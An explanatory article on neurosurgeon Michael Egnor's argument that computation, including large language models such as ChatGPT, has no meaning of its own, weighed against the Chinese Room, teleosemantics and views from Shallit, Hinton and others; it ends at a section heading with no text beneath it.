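# Michael Egnor on why large language models do not understand

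## Who Michael Egnor is and what he claims about ChatGPT

Michael Egnor is an American neurosurgeon who argues that computers cannot think. Applied to ChatGPT, his argument is that the program manipulates symbols without understanding them, and that its answers have meaning only because people wrote its training text and people read the result. He published the core of this argument in July 2018, more than four years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and meant it to cover every computer program.

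Egnor denies that systems such as ChatGPT have minds, however good their output is. In a 2024 podcast, he nevertheless called AI the most profound thing ever to happen to humanity outside religious and spiritual life.

Egnor earned his medical degree from Columbia University and is professor of neurosurgery and pediatrics at Stony Brook University in New York, where he directs the residency program, according to his publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Michael Egnor*. He says he has performed about 7,000 brain operations. Outside medicine he is best known as an advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things were designed by an intelligent being, which scientists reject as pseudoscience. Since 2007 he has written for the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting that view, and he is a senior fellow at its Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence.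 The center publishes Mind Matters News, the website and podcast where most of his remarks about machines have appeared.

His interest in the mind came from his work as a surgeon. On Sean McDowell's show in May 2025, he described a girl born with only about half her brain. He had warned her family that her prospects looked poor, but she grew up normal and rather bright. Mind Matters News printed the passage in *Here's Neurosurgeon Mike Egnor on Sean McDowell's Show*. Other patients with large parts of the brain missing also did well, and Egnor could not reconcile these cases with his textbooks. He found his explanation in the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. He first tried to read Aquinas about twenty years ago but could not follow him until the philosopher Edward Feser's books helped him understand the subject. He now calls himself a Thomistic dualist, meaning he believes a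 human being is one living thing whose soul has bodily powers and two immaterial ones, reason and will. He and the journalist Denyse O'Leary argue for this view in their book *The Immortal Mind*.

Egnor's background doesn't settle whether he is right about chatbots. His surgical experience is evidence about brains, and a person can be wrong about evolution and right about computation. But his background does explain why he has two different arguments for the same conclusion. The 2018 argument is about what computation is, and a reader could accept it without believing in a soul. The argument from Thomistic dualism is about what reason is, and it excludes machines because they are made of matter.

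### His statements on machines and minds

The record from 2018 to 2026 is short on machines and long on minds:

- 11 July 2018: Egnor speaks at the launch of the Walter Bradley Center. Egnor (2018), in *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can't Think*, develops the talk into an article on computation and meaning.
- February 2024: as host of Mind Matters News' *Debunking the Hype of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), he tells the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski that in AI "There's no mind in there."
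- September 2024: he explains Thomistic dualism to Pat Flynn in Mind Matters News' *The Rational Soul* (2024) and announces the coming book. AI does not come up.
- May 2025: Mind Matters News' *Bill Dembski* (2025) presents the Dembski conversation again, with the part on AI almost word for word as in 2024.
- 6 May 2025: he discusses the soul with Sean McDowell.
- 3 June 2025: *The Immortal Mind* appears.
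- 2025: he debates the neuroscientist Christof Koch on mind and brain, with the science writer Michael Shermer as host.
- September 2025: Mind Matters News' *Michael Egnor at The Stream* (2025) reports his interview with John Zmirak on epileptic seizures and abstract thought.
- 1 April 2026: ID the Future's *Egnor vs. Shermer* (2026) carries a conversation with Shermer about God, science and truth.
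- 5 August 2026: ID the Future's *Neurosurgeon and Engineer Critique a Materialist Theory of Consciousness* (2026) carries a conversation with Flynn and the engineer Robert Marks, in which he comments on neural networks and conscious machines.

When Egnor discusses machines in these statements, in 2018, 2024 and 2026, he refers to "computation", "AI" and "my computer". He does not name ChatGPT or large language models, though his guests and colleagues do. In the 2024 podcast, Dembski brings up ChatGPT, says he uses it to look things up, and reports that it solves a physicist friend's undergraduate problems. The 2025 version adds no later opinion, since Dembski still describes a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil as due that year and not yet arrived, as he did in February 2024. Egnor estimated in 2024 that he had written a thousand blog posts for the Discovery Institute's sites, so he may well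 have written one on chatbots, but he is known for the older, more general argument.

Egnor came closest to discussing language models in August 2026. Marks, who teaches at Baylor University and directs the Walter Bradley Center, described the algorithm that trains neural networks, noted that "all the LLMs" use it, and asked whether it resembles the brain's ability to rewire itself. "Very much so," Egnor said, and he thought people could learn a lot from such models. But he thought they could model only movement, perception, memory and emotion. "They're not models of intellect," he said, "because intellect is something different." He was talking about neural networks as models of the brain, so his remark applies to chatbots only by implication.

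Flynn then asked whether AI is or will become conscious. Egnor replied that a patient who told a doctor "my computer has an opinion about politics" would probably end up talking to a psychiatrist, and that belief in the first-person experience of inanimate objects, however complex, is a matter for psychiatry, not engineering. This is closer to ridicule than to argument, but he also objected to emergence, the idea that consciousness appears once a system becomes complex enough. Egnor said that calling something emergent only expresses surprise at it, and that surprise cannot explain how psychological states arise because it is one. Consciousness and understanding are separate matters, however. A system might conceivably grasp what a sentence means without feeling anything, so an argument against machine feeling would not by itself show that machines cannot understand.

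Mind Matters News publishes a good deal about chatbots, but Egnor wrote little of it. Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Walter Bradley Center, wrote its *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human* (2025), although readers might expect Egnor's views on AI from the headline. Stevens writes that the argument of *The Immortal Mind* "can be used to show" that a machine mimicking a brain has no mind, and the article's comparisons between damaged brains and damaged computers are his own. ID the Future's podcast episode *Angus Menuge* presents the case that Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, makes against understanding in large language models.

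Mind Matters News' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025), a summary of Egnor's conversation with Dembski, credits Dembski with stressing that AI is a tool and not a mind, but the closest statement in the transcript is Egnor's.

### How a large language model produces text

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *GPT and Technofetishistic Egotism* explains that an LLM's basic task is to estimate which word will probably come next in a given text.

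The program begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why ChatGPT AI Is Not Reliable* gives the example "Can you help me?", which becomes five tokens: the four words and the question mark. Each token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary, and the program replaces that number with a vector, a long list of numbers whose values come from training. Tokens used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts a token's vector based on the tokens before it. For example, "bank" ends up with a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

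At the end of the stack the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and, for simplicity, that the only candidates are "Paris" with a score of 6, "Lyon" with 3 and "a" with 2. The formula gives them probabilities of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. A chatbot does this several hundred times to write an answer of a few hundred words.

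The weights get their values in stages. In the first, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, nearly all of it written by people, and have it predict each token from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. In the example, the penalty is about 0.07 if the text continues with "Paris" and about 3.1 if it continues with "Lyon". An algorithm called backpropagation, the one Marks had in mind, calculates how much each weight contributed to the penalty, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After very many repetitions, the model predicts human text well. A table of common phrases would not be enough to do this, because most sentences longer than a few words have never occurred before.

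A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT further, using both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *how and why chatgpt failed the turing test* (2023). In supervised training, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training makes the better ones more probable. People can compare answers to decide which are better, or a second model trained to predict their preferences can do so.

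Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes code that must pass a set of tests, and training then makes the sequences of tokens that led to success more likely. Humans choose the problems and write the checks, but the successful solution may be one that no human wrote, so "it repeats what people wrote" is an incomplete description of a recent model. Egnor's claim that all the meaning is human must also account for this stage of training.

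### Intentionality, original meaning and derived meaning

In the example above, the program produced "Paris" by arithmetic on lists of numbers, and no step of the calculation involved the city itself. Egnor's argument depends on whether anything in the process is nevertheless *about* the city.

Philosophers call aboutness intentionality. The term does not refer to doing something on purpose. When a woman wonders where her lost keys are, her thought is about the keys even though she can't see them. Egnor takes the term from Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that all thoughts are about something and that no material object is, in itself, about anything. Egnor also treats "meaning" as another word for intentionality, which lets him move freely between what a thought is about and what a sentence means.

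Ink is a material object, and it can mean something. The usual explanation distinguishes original from derived meaning. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived meaning, since the marks mean milk because English speakers use them that way. If every reader of English vanished, the marks would be only a stain on paper. The shopper's own thought that the milk has run out seems to have original meaning, since nobody has to read or interpret the thought for it to be about milk. Egnor does not use these terms in his 2018 article, but he draws the same distinction when he says that computation contains only "the meaning put into it, and extracted from it, by human minds".

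Almost everyone would agree that "Paris" in a chatbot's answer has derived meaning, because readers take it as the name of the city. Egnor claims that it has no other kind. People who don't share his religion or his dualism can think so too. According to an article in Skeptic, the magazine that Shermer founded, chatbots understand nothing and have "neither syntax nor semantics, only statistics". Others disagree, and Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025) describes the question as hotly debated. Egnor also holds that no machine, whatever its design or size, could have meaning of its own.

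## The argument that computation is blind to meaning

Egnor rules out every machine, including those nobody has built yet, because of what he takes computation to be. His target in July 2018 was computer functionalism, the theory that the mind relates to the brain as software relates to hardware. Egnor's case against it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every thought is about something.
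2. No material object is in itself about anything.
3. A computation matches an input to an output by a rule that takes no account of what either means.
4. Therefore computation is not thought.

Egnor takes the first two premises from Brentano. His example thoughts are about his vacation, politics and his family, and his example objects are a mountain, a rock and a pen. He applies the third premise to computation in any material, whether "silicon, copper, or protoplasm".

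There is a gap between the third premise and the conclusion. A librarian who shelves books by height ignores what they mean, but the books still mean something. Egnor also needs the claim that a computation has no meaning of its own, which he stated explicitly in a March 2020 post: "Computation always lacks meaning in itself." If every thought has meaning in itself and no computation does, then no computation is a thought. This added premise makes the argument valid, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true.

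Egnor has two separate grounds for the added claim. The first is that computation follows rules without regard to meaning, which counts against programs. He also argues from the fact that computers are material objects, and this counts against anything made of matter, including brains.

He restated the argument twice in the next year. In September 2020, in Mind Matters' *Can Computers Think?*, he told the philosopher and computer engineer Bernardo Kastrup that computation matches inputs to outputs "without any semantic content", and that any aboutness in a computer comes from the people who program and use it. In March 2021, in Mind Matters' *Why “the Mind Is Just a Computation” Is a Fatally Flawed Idea*, he added a step. He wrote that a symbol presupposes what it represents, as a map presupposes a city, and that nobody would say the map is the city. He concluded that a thought cannot be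 a symbol, so thinking cannot be the manipulation of symbols.

The new step is weaker than the original argument. Egnor compares thought to the city, the thing that the symbols represent. That fits the words on his screen, which express a thought he already had. But someone who holds that thinking is computation would compare thought to the map. On that view, a thought about Paris is itself a symbol for Paris and presupposes only Paris.

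### Broccoli in a word processor and in a language model

In Egnor's best-known example, a person types "broccoli tastes good" and then "broccoli tastes bad" on the same computer with the same program. The sentences have opposite meanings, yet Egnor says the computation is identical.

A word processor stores each letter as a number. In the standard code, "good" is 103, 111, 111, 100 and "bad" is 98, 97, 100. The program saves the numbers and draws the matching shapes on the screen, so the program is the same for both sentences, but the numbers differ. Using the same equipment for both sentences also proves little, since a person uses one brain to think that broccoli tastes good and, on another day, that it tastes bad. The example is persuasive because the sentence's meaning has no effect on anything else the word processor does.

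A large language model behaves differently. Suppose the text is "Broccoli tastes good, so I will have", and the only candidates for the next token are "more" and "none". The scores below are invented, and the usual formula turns them into probabilities.

| Text so far | Score for "more" | Score for "none" | Probability of "more" | Probability of "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli tastes good, so I will have | 3 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
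| Broccoli tastes bad, so I will have | 1 | 3 | 12% | 88% |

In the first row, exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, and 20.1 divided by their sum is 0.88. Changing one word reverses the prediction, as the meaning of the sentence requires.

Egnor's nearest answer to such a case dates from March 2020, before ChatGPT. In *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn’t know how computers work*, he considered the word "lie", which can mean "recline" or "tell a falsehood". He granted that a word processor can respond to the two senses differently if programmers make it sensitive to context, as they do for grammar checking. "But all of the meaning is put in by humans," he added. That is a fair description of a grammar checker with hand-written rules. In a language model, however, the link between "good" and "more" comes from weights set by training, not from a rule written by a programmer,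 so a defender would have to say that the meaning came from the training text.

A defender can also say that the model responds only to a difference in form. The model receives the word "good" only as the number that stands for it in the vocabulary. If the developers had shuffled those numbers before training, so that "good" had the number that "Tuesday" has now, training would have produced much the same model with different labels, so nothing in the arithmetic depends on what "good" means.

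This reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it changes Egnor's claim. In 2018 he cited as evidence that computers are blind to meaning that they handle opposite sentences identically, and language models don't. Language models also respond to more than spelling. "Delicious" and "good" are spelled differently but have similar vectors because people use them in similar ways, and either would tend to raise the score for "more". If the defender counts this as form too, then "form" covers everything about a sentence that any physical system could detect. No behaviour by a computer could then count against the claim, so it has to rest on the premises alone.

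The example removes one piece of evidence for Egnor's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model understands what broccoli is. A vending machine responds differently to different coins without understanding anything about money.

### The exchange with Jeffrey Shallit

The "lie" example comes from Egnor's long quarrel with Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at Waterloo in Canada, which began over machine learning. In September 2018 Egnor described a book whose binding had cracked at the most popular pages, so that it fell open there, and asked whether the book had learned its readers' needs. Shallit objected that a computer must at least compare values and choose its next step based on the result. "A book with a cracked binding isn't even close," he wrote, as Egnor quotes him in Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!* (2018). Egnor replied that the difference was only one of complexity,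 and added the example of his childhood baseball glove, which became a better glove as it slowly took the shape of his hand, though in his view only he had learned baseball.

Shallit was right that the cases differ, since a glove changes through wear, while a training program measures errors and changes the weights to reduce them. But Egnor's answer doesn't depend on the mechanism, because he defines learning as the acquisition of knowledge and says that only creatures with minds can acquire it. On that definition no machine learns, but someone who thinks machines may have minds has no reason to accept it.

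They returned to the subject in March 2020, after Egnor wrote in a post that computation has no meaning in itself. Shallit, in *Yet More Unsubstantiated Claims by Egnor* (2020), called the claim "a classic blunder" and gave counterexamples. The mathematics program Maple can sum the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and return π²/6, and Shallit asked who could reasonably deny that this answer has meaning. He also quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could handle letters and other symbols as well as numbers. He asked, too, how short-term weather forecasts could be so accurate if the computations behind them had no meaning.

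Egnor answered that all the thinking in the Maple example belongs to Shallit and the programmer. He compared the computer to a printed copy of *Hamlet*, saying that Shakespeare and the reader understand the line about Denmark but the paper, ink and press do not. He said Lovelace was writing about what the engine could process and did not address whether it thinks. In the weather example, he said, people take the measurements, write the programs and interpret the results.

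Egnor has the stronger argument on Lovelace and Maple. The quoted passage contains nothing about thinking, and Egnor never denied that π²/6 means something to people who read it. To refute him, Shallit needed a computation whose meaning doesn't depend on people. The forecast comes closer, because whether its number is right depends only on the weather once people have agreed that the number stands for tomorrow's temperature, but its meaning still depends on that agreement.

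Shallit also objected to a remark that a word processing program "doesn't care" about the opinions its user types. He pointed out that a secretary may not care about the letters the boss dictates but still has a mind. Egnor doesn't mention the secretary in his reply. The objection succeeds against the remark but doesn't affect the main argument, because Egnor denies that computers understand, and the secretary does understand the letters.

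In the same reply, Egnor imagined a pilot who sees stones on a beach that seem to spell "SOS". The stones are a call for help if castaways arranged them, but mean nothing if a storm did. From this he drew a general rule: "Patterns in nature never have meaning unless caused by a mind." The example shows that shape alone is not enough for meaning, but it doesn't show that only a mind can supply what is missing.

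### The Chinese Room

Egnor's 2021 article cites the American philosopher John Searle's more famous argument that following rules is not understanding. Searle published it as an attack on programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

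Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. He uses the rules, which identify Chinese characters only by shape, to choose which characters to hand out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the characters coming in are stories and questions, or that those he hands out are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and people outside find them as good as his answers to questions about English stories. Yet he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

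The best-known objection is the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

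This answer assumes that if something in a person understands Chinese, the person does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the philosopher David Cole's reason for doubting such inferences. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons might think only in Chinese and find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, but he would still understand English. What the parts understand can therefore differ from what the whole understands, so the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands. Searle was right, however, that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that it does. The only evidence was the good answers, and Searle was questioning whether good answers are sufficient evidence.

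The same story applies to a language model, since a person could in principle do its arithmetic by hand. A model with ten billion weights needs roughly twenty billion additions and multiplications for each token. Working nonstop at one per second, a person would need more than six hundred years to produce one token. The man with his rulebook is therefore a poor picture of the process, and intuitions about him may not apply to the model, although the large number of steps is not evidence that it understands.

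Egnor also cites an argument called Searle's Wall. The molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the structure of the old word processor WordStar, and a big enough wall would match any program, including any that a brain runs. If thought were computation, Egnor says, the wall behind him would think. The usual reply is that running a program takes more than matching its pattern afterwards. A computer running WordStar would also have responded correctly if the user had pressed different keys, and the wall has no comparable ability.

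### Can a physical state be about something?

Egnor's first two premises concern minds and matter in general, while the Chinese Room concerns programs. The first premise is that every thought is about something. In 2018 Egnor said this of "all thoughts", and in 2021 he extended it to "all mental states", which is harder to defend. A person can wake up gloomy without being gloomy about anything, and a toothache doesn't seem to be about something in the way that a belief is, though some philosophers reply that the ache is about the tooth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) says only that "many (perhaps all)" mental states are about things. Egnor could exempt moods and pains with little damage to his argument, because the dispute over chatbots is about understanding and belief, which clearly are about things.

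The second premise, that no material object is in itself about anything, matters far more. Egnor supports it with the examples of a mountain, a rock and a pen, which few people would dispute. The brain is the disputed case, and several philosophers have tried to explain how a purely physical brain state could be about something.

One of them was Fred Dretske, who started from the way one event can indicate another. For Dretske, an event indicates a condition if the condition holds and the event, given suitable background circumstances, makes it certain. A ringing doorbell, for example, indicates that someone is pressing the button. Indication is a physical relation that requires no mind to interpret it, and it cannot be mistaken. If a short circuit rings the bell, the ringing doesn't indicate that anyone is pressing the button. A theory of belief, however, has to allow for mistakes. Suppose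 Joan sees a small fox in poor light and believes there is a cat. If her belief were about whatever causes it, it would be about "a cat or a small fox", and it would be true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Dretske's solution appeals to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it is too diseased to pump, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Similarly, evolution or learning might give a brain state the function of indicating cats. When a fox triggers that state, the state fails to perform its function, and this failure is the mistake. The function must not depend on anyone's intentions, or the theory would assume the aboutness it is meant to explain. A computer trackpad's function comes from its designer's intentions, so it couldn't be the source of original meaning.

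Ruth Millikan looked instead at how a signal is used. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her approach with a monkey's alarm call, distinguishing the monkey that makes the call from the monkeys that respond to it. The response determines what the call means. Suppose the hearers run up a tree, which helps them survive if a leopard is near and not otherwise. Then the call means that a leopard is near, without anyone having to decide that it would, and it is false when there is no leopard nearby.

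Philosophers disagree about whether such theories work. According to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University told the blogger that people there consider the project a failure, partly because nobody solved the disjunction problem. The blogger thought that Dretske, Millikan and others had made important progress. Because the theories are disputed, they don't refute Egnor's second premise, but they do show that it needs an argument, which examples of rocks and pens don't provide.

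The premise is also in tension with Egnor's own philosophy. As a Thomistic dualist, he counts perception and memory among the soul's bodily powers, and seeing a dog or remembering a house is surely about the dog or the house. If so, something bodily can have aboutness. In the conversation with Kastrup, Egnor even suggested that natural processes point to an end much as thoughts point to an object, and asked whether this implies a person behind nature. A Thomist can answer that a living body is more than a material object, because a soul makes it the kind of thing it is. But then computers would lack aboutness because they are not alive, and being material would not be enough to rule it out.

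### Neurons are blind to meaning too

Egnor's argument also seems to apply to the brain. A neuron fires when the signals reaching it push its voltage past a threshold, and the chemistry is the same whether the person likes broccoli or hates it. Denyse O'Leary, Egnor's co-author, accepts in Mind Matters' *When the Computer Tried Being a Mind, It Almost…* (2024) that one can also view the firing of neurons as inputs and outputs that follow chemical rules. If following rules that don't depend on meaning prevents a computer from thinking, it should prevent a brain from thinking as well.

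For a materialist, this is a reason to reject the argument. People think with their brains, the materialist says, so parts that are blind to meaning must be able to form a whole that thinks. Shallit takes this view. In *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), he argued against the psychologist Robert Epstein that anything that both stores and processes information is a computer, and that brains do both. He pointed out that he can roughly draw a dollar bill but not the mineral fletcherite, which he has never seen, so his brain must store something about one but not the other. This supports the claim that brains hold representations, but it doesn't show that computation is all there is to thinking.

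Egnor accepts that his argument also applies to brains. In another reply to Shallit, which Mind Matters summarises, he wrote that "brains don't learn either. Only minds learn," and described learning as an ability of the whole human being, not of any single organ. In the conversation with Dembski that Mind Matters News published in May 2025, he said that the chemistry and physics of the brain "are not propositions" and have no truth value. If brain chemistry fully determined what a materialist says, he argued, the materialist's opinions would be "just some kind of secretion". He concludes that the brain does not produce thought, and he offers separate evidence from neurosurgery that reason is immaterial.

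The remark about propositions proves less than Egnor wants. The chemistry of ink is not true or false either, yet a sentence printed in ink can be, so one physical thing can have both a chemical description and a meaning. Egnor would answer that the printed sentence gets its meaning from minds. That is correct, but the dispute is about whether a brain state must also get its meaning from somewhere else.

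Searle denied that running a program is enough for thought, but he didn't go as far as Egnor. He held that brains cause minds and that aboutness is a product of the brain's causal powers. He therefore accepted that programs are blind to meaning but denied that matter is. In his view "only a machine could think", namely a brain or a machine with equivalent powers. An artificial brain could qualify, but not merely by running a program. Searle didn't identify the necessary powers, so his position gives no test for which machines have them.

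## Whether the meaning in a chatbot's answer is only borrowed

Egnor argues that a computer's output has only the meaning people give it, and he uses this to explain why AI can look intelligent. In *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys* (Mind Matters, 2019), which endorses a blog post by Edward Feser, he wrote that all the mathematics, literature and thought in a program "is really just human thought". He compared believing that AI is intelligent to believing that the voice on a telephone comes from a mind inside the telephone.

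He returned to the idea in his 2024 conversation with Dembski for Mind Matters News. "Everything in AI is human," he said, describing AI as a tool people use to express themselves. He granted that the result could be intricate and include things nobody predicted, "but it's still all us." Dembski called large language models the biggest development in AI he had seen, but objected that they need far more data than people do.

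Egnor stated his view most clearly in *Artificial Intelligence Is Nothing Like a Brain — or a Mind* (Mind Matters, May 2025). He wrote that people who interact with AI are really interacting with "software designers and programmers, not computers", and that "the only meaning in AI is the meaning humans have put into it." He compared AI to the Wizard of Oz, a man working a machine from behind a curtain. He made a similar point in *The Immortal Mind* (Christian Medical & Dental Associations podcast, January 2026), where he said that his cheap Casio watch doesn't know what time it is, and neither does a smartwatch or an atomic clock.

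Egnor doesn't mention training text in any of these statements. He credits the meaning to designers and programmers, which fits a grammar checker with hand-written rules but not a language model. To cover ChatGPT, he would have to say that the writers of the training text supplied the meaning and the readers of the answer recover it. This is a natural extension of his view, though he doesn't put it that way.

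Egnor's extended claim is that a chatbot's words mean something, that their meaning comes from people, and that the model doesn't grasp it. These three points don't depend on one another as closely as he suggests. A tourist who reads a Finnish sentence aloud from a phrasebook says something meaningful without understanding it. A Finnish child who says the same sentence also got the words from other people, but understands it. So knowing where the meaning came from doesn't settle whether the speaker grasps it.

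### Whether the words mean anything

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's output is literally meaningless, because the right intentions are missing. Intentions might matter because they can settle what an ambiguous word means. If a woman says "I'll meet you at the bank", her intention decides whether she means a riverbank or the place where she keeps her money. If a chatbot has nothing in mind, its sentences may only look like English, as stones thrown up by a storm may look like a call for help.

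People can learn when a museum closes from a chatbot's answer even if the answer has no meaning, just as they can learn a tree's age from its rings, which are not a statement. Errors are a harder problem for the view that the answer is meaningless. If the chatbot says the museum closes at five and it really closes at four, the answer is false, but a meaningless string of letters can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view implies that people who correct a chatbot are correcting a sentence they themselves have read into its output.

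Jumbly Grindrod (2024), another philosopher, argues that a model's output is meaningful even if the model has no mind. He applies two theories of how words get their meaning. In Gareth Evans's theory of names, people acquainted with a city establish a practice of calling it "Paris", and others can join the practice without ever going there. In Ruth Millikan's theory, which also covers alarm calls, speakers keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for them and their hearers, and each new use inherits that function from earlier ones. A model produces "Paris" because of how people have used the word, so its "Paris" can inherit the same reference.

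A paper on the website nonsite.org argues that a chatbot's words get their reference from its designers' intentions. This is close to what Egnor wrote in 2025. Designers never think about most of the sentences their model produces, but a general intention might be enough. The designer of a station departure board doesn't know which trains will run next year, but intends that whatever appears under "Platform" will name a platform. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers intend its English words to have their ordinary meanings.

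Egnor has to reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion, since he says that AI contains meaning put there by people. Grindrod's account supports his view better than his own remark about programmers does, because it explains how writers who never heard of ChatGPT could give its words their meaning. But on that account, people ordinarily borrow meaning too. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, so everyone who uses his name today got it from someone else.

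### Whether the model grasps what they mean

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, says that language models do understand. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he argued that calling them glorified autocomplete is misleading because older autocomplete programs stored common sequences of words. A language model instead turns words into features, the numbers in their vectors, and learns how the features of one word affect those of another. Hinton holds that understanding consists of these features and their interactions, in people as well as in machines.

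Hinton also gave the example of a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years' time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. Hinton also didn't accept that invented facts show a lack of understanding, because people fill gaps in memory with plausible details and believe them too.

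Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, explain the same abilities without attributing a mind to the model. They argue that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, and that a model can capture the statistical outlines of those patterns. But patterns in text reflect only part of meaning, since people use language in more ways than writing. This view is close to Egnor's but doesn't require a soul.

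Their explanation works well for a model that gives "delicious" and "good" similar vectors. It works less well for the paint puzzle, where the answer depends on comparing the time the paint takes to fade with the owner's deadline. If a model can get that answer from patterns of use, then modelling those patterns already includes much of what people do when they reason about paint. Durt and colleagues could still say that the model lacks what people get from living among painted walls.

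Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, also denies that the models understand, but in his talk notes, *Language Writ Large*, he asks how they perform so remarkably if they don't. Egnor's comparisons don't explain this. The Wizard of Oz and the caller on the telephone are people speaking at that moment, whereas ChatGPT can answer while all its designers are asleep. A book is a better comparison, since its author may be long dead, but a book can't reply to a question its author never considered.

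Egnor's comparison with a watch is no better. An atomic clock is more accurate than a Casio, and Egnor is right that accuracy alone would never amount to knowing the time. But a language model also differs from a watch in how much it can do with the information. Given the time, a timetable and the distance to the station, it can work out that the user will miss the train and suggest a later one. Someone may deny that this is understanding, but the comparison doesn't show that they are right, because none of the clocks can do anything similar.

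Feser's post, which Egnor quoted with approval in 2019, contains a more general reply to Hinton. Feser argued that being more convincing doesn't make a simulation real, just as a better trick doesn't make a conjuror's magic real. This holds for sawing a woman in half, which a conjuror can appear to do without doing it. But a machine that simulates adding two numbers and always gets the right total has found the total. Hinton thinks understanding is like addition. Egnor and Feser think it is like the sawing, but the comparison with conjuring assumes this without giving a reason for it.

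Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness alone would not give a model meaning of its own; its words might still get their meaning from people. Aboutness may also be possible without consciousness. The writer Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, describes a person who is unconsciously monitoring a sound. Something in the person's mind must represent the sound, and some philosophers hold that this representation is about the sound. Egnor moves between consciousness and aboutness without saying so. When the host of the CMDA podcast asked him whether robots would ever be self-aware, he answered that they have no souls, and illustrated this with a watch that doesn't *know* the time.

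### Words that people borrow from one another

Children get their words from other people, and nobody concludes from this that children don't understand those words. If borrowing ruled out understanding, only the person who coined a word could understand it. Egnor therefore needs some other difference between the child and the model to show that the model doesn't understand.

In his conversation with Dembski, Egnor mentioned the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little language to account for everything they can do with it, so they must bring something of their own. He called this "a wonderful analogy to AI" and suggested that a computer could never figure out some things, however much input it received. Dembski added that ChatGPT had processed hundreds of billions of words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will hear about 73 million in ten years, and 300 billion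 is roughly four thousand times as many.

These numbers show that children learn language differently and far more efficiently, but not what a language model lacks once it has learned. Someone who needs a thousand lessons to learn chess may understand it as well as a prodigy who needed ten. Chomsky's argument is also about learners who receive too little input, whereas language models receive a great deal.

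A better defence of Egnor is that the child has seen and tasted broccoli, while a model trained on text has only read about it. This difference is real, but it concerns contact with things rather than the source of the words. Children also know about many things they have had no contact with. They learn about dinosaurs, Julius Caesar and the far side of the Moon largely from what people tell them. Similarly, people who have been blind from birth talk sensibly about colours.

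Suppose a patient of Egnor's tells her family that she has an astrocytoma, a kind of brain tumour. She couldn't define the word or recognise the cells under a microscope, but she has told them exactly what she has, because she and her doctors mean the same thing by the word. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. The case supports Grindrod, since it shows that a word can have a precise meaning even when the speaker doesn't fully understand it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that she at least intends to use the word as her doctors do.

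The astrocytoma example also shows that grasp comes in degrees. The patient knows that she has a tumour in her brain and that it may be dangerous, and a surgeon knows far more. Egnor's comparisons with watches and books don't help with partial cases, because watches and books grasp nothing. His defender can answer that the patient grasps a little about astrocytomas only because she grasps other words, such as "brain" and "danger", from her own experience. A model that has only text could explain its borrowed words only with other borrowed words. Harnad made a similar point in 1990, when he compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

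### Pictures, and trial and error

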